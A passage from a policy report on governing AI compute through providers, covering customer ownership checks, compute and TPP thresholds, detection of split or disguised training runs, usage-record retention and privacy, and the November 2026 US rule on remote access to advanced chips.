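In a separate Singapore case, prosecutors have charged Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen who held senior posts at two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors say the two companies bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia chips from another firm, Aperia International, in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. They allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected with crime by Aperia. Tom's Hardware reports that five people and six companies now face charges in the wider case. The accusations are untested, and the charges against Shi do not establish who eventually used the servers.

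In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that American export controls bar Huawei from using. TSMC reportedly found that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and it stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. If the chip did come through Sophgo's order, TSMC did not know whom it was manufacturing for, even though Sophgo was a real, established customer.

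### Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent

A provider can trace its customer's ownership up to a company or person that nobody else controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends partly on this tracing, because it covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership or control.

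This works well for a subsidiary like Apex. The Straits Times found that Apex's immediate owner is a holding company in the Cayman Islands and its ultimate owner is Alibaba Group Holding. Alibaba is also incorporated there, so a rule based on the place of incorporation would have missed it. A headquarters test is better, though it gives companies a reason to move their head offices. Some Chinese firms have already set up in Singapore to reduce the risks of tension with Washington, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing".

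Checking who owned Megaspeed would have revealed much less about its relationship with Alibaba. The filings list Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner. Alibaba was a customer, and an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing. A lender with a claim on a company's equipment may have considerable influence over the company without owning any shares. To find such influence, a chip supplier would have to ask a buyer about large loans, pledged assets and the customers that provide most of its revenue.

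Ownership thresholds also leave gaps. If five people each hold 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% threshold that banks usually apply, and the person named as controlling the company may only be a hired director. If a contract developer is independent of its client, the client will not appear in even a complete record of the developer's ownership.

### Passing duties down the contract

An operator can require each intermediary to check the next one, rather than trying to identify everyone in the chain itself. In the five-country chain, the operator's contract could require the reseller to identify its customers, keep records and allow an audit, and could forbid further resale unless the next buyer accepted the same terms. The developer would have to say whether it was training for someone else and who would receive the weights. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already uses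 part of this approach for companies that rent the chips.

Such clauses make good use of what each company knows, and they create evidence. If the developer declares that it has no outside client and then sends the weights to one, the reseller can show a clear breach of contract without proving that the client intended harm.

A false declaration about the final user can give police in another country grounds to investigate. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case that has since widened to include Aperia. Whether or not those charges succeed, suppliers make such charges possible by asking for a written statement about the final user.

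The weakness is that each company polices its own paying customers. The operator usually has no contract with the developer and so cannot sue it directly, while the reseller loses money if its checks reveal a problem. In the shell-company experiment, telling firms about the international rules did not make them significantly more likely to comply. Mentioning the US tax authority reduced the share of enquiries in which American firms made an offer with no identity check from 11.1% to 7.6%. But most of the change came from firms not replying, and hardly any in either group asked for certified identification. Fear of an enforcer may therefore make resellers turn away obvious risks without making them better at checking other customers.

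An independent auditor not chosen by the reseller could help by comparing the reseller's customer list with the operator's usage records and reporting unexplained gaps to the regulator, while keeping the customers' names from the operator. This would address the reseller's worry about losing its customers, but auditing every link in the resale chain would cost money. A provider could reduce the cost by limiting large customers to one level of resale.

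A poorly designed contract term may also permit most of what it is meant to prevent. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If operators measure business by capacity, a site with 20,000 H100s could still rent 9,800 to Chinese companies, about 13 times the new American rule's licensing threshold. An operator could also meet the condition by counting a Singapore reseller as non-Chinese, even if the reseller's customers were Chinese.

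### Registers of beneficial owners

A public register of beneficial owners would let a provider check a customer's answer against another source, but the information is only useful if someone has verified it. Findley and colleagues found entries in the British register for a "Mr Jesus Christ" who lived in "Heaven". They suggest that unverified registers may explain why a decade of reform had no visible effect on their results, though they accept that their experiment was not designed to measure the effect of registers. Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and owners in November 2025.

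The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to require most small American companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. A foreign developer can therefore form a company in Delaware without reporting its owners to the federal register. The law lets government agencies use the register, and banks if the customer consents, but makes no such provision for cloud companies.

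That gap is particularly unfortunate because 41.5% of the US firms that replied in the shell-company experiment asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst states.

EU countries must keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, but compute providers do not have unrestricted access to them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered too much with privacy. A directive adopted in 2024 opens the registers to people with a "legitimate interest", and member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Those who qualify include journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and businesses that want to keep money laundering out of a planned transaction. A cloud company trying to enforce export controls, or to find out who is behind a large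 training run, may not qualify. The directive also requires registers to verify what companies submit, but governments have until July 2027 to apply most of its provisions.

Governments could fix the access problem by adding large compute providers to the list of businesses entitled to search registers of company controllers. Coverage is harder to fix because a customer can choose where to incorporate. Singapore, for instance, keeps its central register closed to the public, so a foreign chip supplier could not have used it to investigate Swiftdata.

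The shell-company experiment suggests that company-formation firms are a better place to intervene. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered the fictitious consultants a company without asking for identification. Findley and colleagues report that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, and recommend licensing the firms, auditing them and punishing those that do not keep proof of identity. A compute provider could then give more weight to a certificate from a country that does this, and ask for more evidence from a company formed elsewhere.

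### Sharing information between providers

Providers could warn one another about customers they have refused. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not put the company on its public blacklist until 17 months later. Other suppliers got some warning from press reports in October 2025, but before then a server maker or cloud company might have checked Megaspeed carefully and found nothing to worry about.

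Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks warn each other about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow the rules. Compute providers have no equivalent, so a provider that wrongly called a customer a smuggler could be sued for defamation, in addition to the risk under competition law.

The shared record would have to include more than company names, because a refused customer can form a new company within days. Directors, company secretaries, addresses and sources of payment could connect the new company to the old one. A simple search of such details would have linked Swiftdata to Megaspeed. Such searches would also produce many false matches, because one formation agent may provide the same address and secretary to hundreds of unrelated businesses.

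If providers shared reports of suspicious customers through an exchange, a wrongly accused customer could lose access to every large provider at once, which might put an AI start-up out of business. It would be safer for a regulator to run the exchange, accept only reports with stated evidence, tell customers about adverse entries when this would not compromise an investigation, and correct mistakes. The exchange would still cover only customers that at least one member had examined closely enough to suspect, so it would probably miss a contract developer with real staff, a good credit record and one undisclosed client.

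## Compute thresholds and usage records

A provider can measure how much compute a customer uses even when it cannot be sure who the customer is. Most proposals for overseeing AI through compute providers therefore include a threshold, an amount of compute above which the customer needs permission or the provider has to check and report. Officials need the provider's usage records to find out whether a customer has crossed it.

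### Capacity and accumulated use

A capacity threshold applies to the computing power a customer can use at one time. An accumulated threshold applies to the total number of operations the customer carries out. Electricity contracts make a similar distinction between kilowatts and kilowatt-hours. The earlier formula for the size of a training run connects the two, with each chip's actual speed written as its peak speed times its utilisation:

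FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Capacity is the product of the first two terms. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. A reasonable assumption for a large training run is 40%, and Heim and colleagues use 34% in one of their examples.

President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as the largest computing clusters. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

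A provider can apply a capacity threshold before any work begins, because the number of chips is in the order. But the order shows only what the customer could do, and a film studio may rent as many chips as an AI laboratory. A threshold on accumulated compute is closer to what worries safety officials, since models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. However, a customer may cross it late in a training run. A run that needs 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, at a steady rate, passes 10^26 on day 80.

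To act sooner, the provider has to estimate the total compute from the reservation. Heim and colleagues call this estimate the theoretical compute budget, and they call the figure based on measurements of the chips the empirical budget. The total is easy to estimate when a customer reserves chips for months, but some customers rent by the hour or even the second and can keep extending, which makes it harder.

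### Total processing performance

US export controls measure a chip's capacity as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations because it is a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by the bit length of 16 gives 15,832. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 1,979 × 8 gives the same result.

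Aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The November 2026 US rule on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, which the National Law Review converts into equivalent hardware. Its list includes Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips and AMD's MI325X.

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
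| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758, or 95 servers of eight |
| MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

As chips improve, it takes less equipment to reach the same threshold. It takes most of a hundred servers with H100s, but only four racks of B300s, which would fit in a small room. American officials have also used much higher figures. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 9,000 H100s.

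TPP only roughly measures what a group of chips can do together. It leaves out the network, so 758 chips spread across a building count the same as 758 in one fast cluster. It also uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. The B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one, so 223 B300s would normally train a model more slowly than 758 H100s.

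### What 758 H100s can do

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP and about one year to reach 10^25. A developer would need around 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within 18 months, and they put the typical run at about 100 days. A threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which could do only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 18 months. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch anyone training a frontier model from scratch with a single provider.

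A compute threshold is much less reliable for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A customer with 758 H100s would reach that in under four days, and one with a tenth as many chips in under six weeks. Some fine-tuning needs only one server. Seferis and Fist point to research in which people cheaply removed the safety training from models whose weights anyone can download. A threshold on capacity or accumulated use that was low enough to catch this would be impractical, because it would also catch almost every other customer.

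Running a trained model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about three times as many. Running a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each one. Even at 10% utilisation, 758 H100s could produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,500 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A customer just under the capacity threshold could therefore run thousands of copies of a dangerous model.

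A threshold on training FLOP does not count the operations used to run a trained model. If a regulator counted every operation instead, large chatbot companies would cross the threshold within months without training anything. A provider has to know which operations are training to sensibly apply a threshold on accumulated operations.

### Splitting work among providers

A developer could avoid reporting thresholds by splitting a large AI workload among several compute providers, which researchers call compute structuring. Money launderers sometimes do the same with a large payment, dividing it into smaller ones that are each below the amount a bank must report. Suppose a regulator sets each provider two thresholds per customer, 12 million TPP and 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wants to do 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs about 2,940 H100s. If it rents a quarter of them from each of four providers,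 it stays below both thresholds at every provider.

| | One provider's record | All four records together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s in use | 735 | 2,940 | 758 |
| Aggregate TPP | 11.6 million | 46.5 million | 12 million |
| FLOP over 100 days | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Each provider could truthfully report that the developer was below both thresholds. Only someone with all four records would see that the developer had nearly four times the permitted capacity.

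The developer could also use the providers in turn, renting all 2,940 chips from one for 25 days and then taking a saved copy of the model to the next. Each provider would still record only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the first would immediately see a customer renting 46.5 million TPP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total. With a capacity threshold, providers can detect this kind of splitting without exchanging records, but they would have to pool their records to detect a developer that uses all four providers at once.

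Seferis and Fist propose that each provider classify its large jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed at which the servers exchange data. A job that exceeds set limits on all three, or that the customer declares as training, would count as training. A job that exceeds only one or two would count as potential training. The limit on total operations would be about a hundredth of the legal threshold, to catch pieces of a larger run.

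A central body would then collect the records of each customer's jobs from all providers. It would add up jobs that followed one another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or rate was above the legal limit, an inspector would investigate. In the four-provider example, each share is 25 times the lower limit, so the central body would receive records of all four.

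Seferis and Fist judge the method "likely feasible" after reasoning through the ways a developer could split a run, but they do not test it on real providers' records. They assume that fewer than ten providers could host frontier training. That may be true of a whole run, but a developer that splits its run can also use dozens of providers too small to host all of it. A developer could also defeat both this method and the comparison of customer lists described earlier by using a different subsidiary with each provider.

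Heim and colleagues expected the inconvenience of splitting work across providers to deter many developers. If a new model needed ten times the threshold, its developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and avoid notice at all of them. This is a good argument for a threshold just above the size of current models, but it is weaker when the developer needs only four providers, as in the example.

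Heim and Egan recommended that the United States also monitor use below the threshold. Besides revealing large jobs split up to stay under it, this might show a foreign company moving many small jobs to rented chips to free its own chips at home for training, in which case the rented chips would never train anything large.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. A developer with 758 H100s would need over ten years to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If the estimates hold, the same developer could wait two years, train an equally capable model with about a ninth of the compute, and finish a little over three years from now.

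By then the leading developers would have much better models. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival may not mind, but one that fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, has gained only a few years. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold should not be an end in itself. Like Al Ramiah and colleagues, they want a mechanism for updating it.

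Changing the compute threshold may not be enough, because developers now use compute differently. Since late 2024 they have used much more of it after the initial training, partly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. They also let finished models run longer before answering, which uses more compute for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules, and that researchers still lack a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

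Progress in distributed training makes it easier to split a training run. In ordinary training, groups of chips with copies of the same model share their updates after every step. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model contains, so this normally requires very fast links. Newer methods let each group train for many steps between exchanges. In experiments that Seferis and Fist describe, researchers cut the traffic about 500-fold, though with models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers with eight H100s each.

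A larger example is INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2024. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The developers used about a trillion tokens of training data, which implies roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the executive order's main threshold. The run therefore shows that the approach works across the internet, but it was too small to show that it works at the frontier.

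Splitting a run this way still produces network traffic, which providers already meter. If a model had 100 billion parameters and each took one byte to send, a group of chips would send out 100 gigabytes every 38 minutes, or nearly four terabytes a day. Seferis and Fist think the regular transfers would reveal what the developer was doing, since a training run normally needs to exchange little data with the outside world. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less optimistic, because a developer can make the timing irregular and providers would struggle to recognise the pattern without sharing information. Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

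### What a provider's records reveal

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already collect much of the information a regulator would need, mostly to bill customers correctly and keep their machines running.

| Record | What it shows | Could a customer distort it? |
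|---|---|---|
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Cluster: power use, traffic between servers | How hard the machines are working, and which of them share a job | Yes, but its work would probably slow down |
| Server and chip: how busy the processors and memory are | The kind of work, and a closer estimate of total operations | Yes, but its work would probably slow down |
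| The customer's code, data and settings | Which model the customer is training, and on what data | Providers do not normally see these |

Billing records are the least detailed usage records, but they are the hardest to falsify because the customer wants the chips it pays for. A provider can calculate that a customer reserving 20,000 H100s for 90 days will do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It can therefore tell, without inspecting what runs on the machines, that this customer deserves more attention than one with 50 chips.

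Power and network records help show what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The servers exchange data with each other in a regular pattern, and little of it leaves the cluster. Servers running a chatbot constantly receive requests and send answers, and they may be busier in the afternoon than at night. Power use alone gives only an approximate count of operations, because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

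A provider sees less when a customer has a whole server to itself, because the provider may have no software there to take readings from the chips. It then has to rely on the network, which it still controls, and on power meters outside the machine.

### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers combine automatic checks with customers' own declarations. A provider would first list the few kinds of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would run known jobs on them and use the recorded readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. Customers renting such a cluster would declare what they were doing. If the classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was uncertain, staff would follow up.

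In 2024, the evidence for such classifiers came from research computers. One team used records of more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial providers would do as well, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on only a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

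Newer tests have better results and account for attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models. They used nine standard readings, taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the chip. The readings do not reveal the customer's code or data, and taking them does not noticeably slow the chip. Using 30 seconds of readings, a classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a GPU was training.

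The researchers then spent five rounds trying to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier was right about 95% of the time on average for most kinds of disguise it had not seen before. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguised training that used several GPUs was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of GPUs, but the largest machines in the test had only eight.

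Training is hard to hide because it requires extra computation. A model first processes a piece of text as it would in ordinary use, then calculates how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. A developer can spread this extra work out or hide it among other activity, but that makes training slower and more expensive. Rahman works at MIRI, which has an interest in showing that governments could enforce its draft treaty. The researchers have published their code, so other teams can test the claim.

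Even so, a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At the reported rates, it would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 300 of the others, so three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong. The provider could reduce false alarms by checking only customers above a capacity threshold and by watching a job for days before raising an alert. Watching longer would help less if an unusual but harmless job looked like training the whole time.

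All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer that controls only its own software cannot easily change what the provider measures, but a company that owns its chips could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware, secure transmission and a way to confirm that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

An outside meter avoids some of this difficulty because it does not depend on the computer's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power going into a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was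 especially easy to recognise when the software updated the model's weights.

A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than one for each chip, but its readings would mix many jobs together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that looks for the repeating rhythm of one dominant training run among smaller jobs. The paper uses simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial at a real site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings closer to what an inspector would face, since they include training hidden in work the operator declared as serving a finished model.

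Reinforcement learning may be the hardest case for all these methods. The model generates many answers, which is inference, and developers use the results to adjust its weights, which is training. Even if a classifier labelled both parts correctly, the provider would still need a rule on whether the inference counts towards the threshold.

### Retention and reporting

Providers need to keep usage records long enough for an investigator to find them after something has gone wrong. A developer might take 18 months to train a model, and officials might first hear of it when someone misuses it two years later. American explosives dealers keep transaction records for five years, which would cover this case. India's 2022 directions require providers to keep customer details for five years after the customer leaves, but system logs for only 180 days.

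Storing nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips would cost little. At four bytes per reading, they come to about 31 gigabytes a day, or 11 terabytes a year. Detailed readings are sensitive, which is a better reason than storage cost to delete them early. A provider could keep daily totals for five years and second-by-second readings for a few months, with a duty to preserve the second-by-second readings if an investigation begins.

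Heim and colleagues want providers to give regulators general usage figures on request but keep the details confidential unless an enforcement case or a court requires their disclosure. Providers might also spot-check less risky customers and monitor riskier ones continuously. One option is for providers to report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

That option would protect privacy, but it would not catch work split among providers. In the four-provider example, no provider has grounds for suspicion, so none would send a report. To find the developer, the central body would need routine totals for every customer above a much lower limit. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, which would keep the totals fairly anonymous. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, and someone trustworthy would have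 to hold the list matching identifiers to companies.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot from a customer's usage records, even though they do not contain the customer's code. A sudden rise to 50,000 chips suggests that a laboratory has begun a major training run, and a fall three months later suggests that it has finished. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to AI developers while building models of their own, and they already have such records for billing. A monitoring duty would give them a reason to collect more detail, so the law would have to keep that detail from staff who develop or sell competing models.

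Detailed readings may also reveal more than researchers intend. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving, but they cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second contain far less information than those measurements. A faster meter is riskier, but Gargiulo and Kulp found that the useful part of the signal was mostly below 20 kilohertz, so an inspector's meter could discard the rest before storing anything.

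Privacy law is a further obstacle. A company's total chip-hours are not usually personal data, but records of which employee logged in, when and from where often are. European law generally requires a legal basis for each use of such data, so a provider that collected it for billing could not simply reuse it for policing. Providers would need a clear statutory duty and would have to tell customers what they collected. The burden would be lighter if the duty applied only to very large customers, most of which are companies.

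Customers may eventually be able to prove certain facts without disclosing their records. Many recent AI chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can provide evidence of what software ran inside it. A developer might use one to show that it had completed a required safety test, or had not trained on a particular data set, while keeping the model secret. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

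These safeguards leave open which government should receive the records. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. In 2022, according to Heim and colleagues, the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers of either country's providers could reasonably fear that records given to a safety regulator would reach that country's intelligence services. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States.

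Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. This would require an agreement between the two governments, and the provider would have to know where the customer is based. In the five-country chain, only the reseller could tell the operator that the developer was in country E.

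## The American rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the United States turned several of these ideas into binding law. Its rule on remote access combines a capacity threshold with ownership tracing and customer checks, and applies them to data centres in other countries. The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies and other restricted users. It provides no oversight of frontier laboratories unconnected to those users.

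### From exports to remote access

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS repeated this advice in 2014 and also said that foreigners could remotely run programs on American servers without a licence, as long as they could not download the programs and received no controlled technology.

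This advice became important for AI after October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips even to a friendly country if the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data centre abroad. The regulation did not expressly cover a Chinese company that rented chips in someone else's data centre.

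Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced American chips. The National Law Review attributes this mostly to new data centres that rented computing power to customers in China, and partly to suspected smuggling of chips into the country.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a much broader attempt to control where computing power went. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) explains that the rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with terms that depended on which of three tiers the country was in. Eighteen allies and partners faced few limits, and arms-embargoed countries remained largely barred. Most other countries were in the middle tier, which capped how much computing power each could import.

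The Diffusion Rule also began to restrict remote access. Under an exception for companies from allied countries, recipients of certain shipments had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside those countries. According to Hogan Lovells, renting the chips out as IaaS counted as a transfer. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, so a provider might have needed a licence to hand over a model that a foreign customer had trained on its chips.

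Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

In guidance published at the same time, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to provide chips to a foreign cloud company that would train models for Chinese customers, if the suppliers knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also listed warning signs of smuggling. The guidance did not prohibit ordinary commercial renting.

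Exporters could not be sure which requirements still applied, because BIS had dropped the Diffusion Rule without repealing it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 licence requirement into a different section of the regulations. On 12 May 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, decided that BIS's announcement dropping the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical effect, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but thought the decision added to the confusion.

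BIS (2026) responded on 31 May with guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. It added that genuine data-centre operators that were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using their existing chips "until further notice".

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would explicitly allow BIS to control remote access. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that existing controls gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions by using the cloud, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends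 in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### When a supplier needs a licence

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 15 November without waiting for the bill. It took effect four days later as an interim final rule, which applies before the public has commented on it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", following an executive order.

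The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It requires a licence when all of these conditions are met:

1. Someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country.

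2. The items are going to a data centre outside the United States, in any country.

3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which is about the capacity of 758 H200s.

4. That access is for a company headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, or for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

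5. The person making the shipment or transfer has "knowledge" of this. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability.

The usual licence exceptions do not apply, but BIS considers applications case by case, so the rule does not completely ban these rentals. BIS can also send a company a letter requiring a licence for particular items or customers. The restrictions cover most leading AI chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because the United States claims authority over foreign-made chips produced with American technology.

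American rules normally exempt many foreign products that contain only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that suppliers cannot use that exemption under this rule. A server maker in another country therefore cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own product.

Condition 4 reaches further down the ownership chain than the Entity List currently does. A 2025 rule would have extended the list to many affiliates of listed companies, but BIS has suspended the rule until January 2027.

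BIS also reads the rule to cover some customers that have no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation applies the requirement to a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. This covers the contract developer with a Chinese client. But the phrase "providing SI models" is vague. Read broadly, it might cover a European company that runs a chatbot on rented chips and sells access to a Chinese airline, even though the airline never decides what the chips compute.

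### An example with two linked sites

Suppose an operator in Japan has two data centres, and a company whose parent is in Shenzhen rents 400 H200s at each. One H200 has a TPP of 15,832.

| | H200s rented | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| First site | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Second site | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Both sites | 800 | 12,665,600 |

Each site alone is well below the threshold, but together they provide about 12.7 million TPP. If the two are "linked data centers", a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence before shipping more advanced chips there.

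Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough, even without a dedicated cable. Many cloud companies run their sites this way for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service available if one building loses power. An operator could stay below the threshold by separating the two systems and making sure that the Shenzhen customer could not use them as a single pool.

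The law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether a data centre should add together the computing power rented by several smaller customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 700 H200s at one site. Each has access to about 11.1 million TPP, and together they have 111 million. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that restricted "companies" receive, which suggests adding them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in its introduction to the rule, refers to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity", which could mean counting each company separately. It would be sensible for a data centre to add them together until BIS explains how it counts.

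### What suppliers have to ask

A chip or server supplier normally deals with the data centre, so it cannot see who rents the chips. A note to § 744.24 therefore requires the supplier to obtain enough information about the data centre's KYC checks to show BIS that it had no knowledge of a restricted use. That information includes whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

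That question is broader than condition 4, because a company in Singapore might have a controlling investor in Shanghai without having a Chinese ultimate parent in the usual sense. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off subsidiaries. Holland & Knight reads the note as extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, a lender with great influence over a company might matter too, and Alibaba's financing of Megaspeed suggests that it should.

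If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a restricted use. The supplier can rebut this presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. Without the presumption, a supplier would be safer not asking questions, because it could then truthfully say it did not know.

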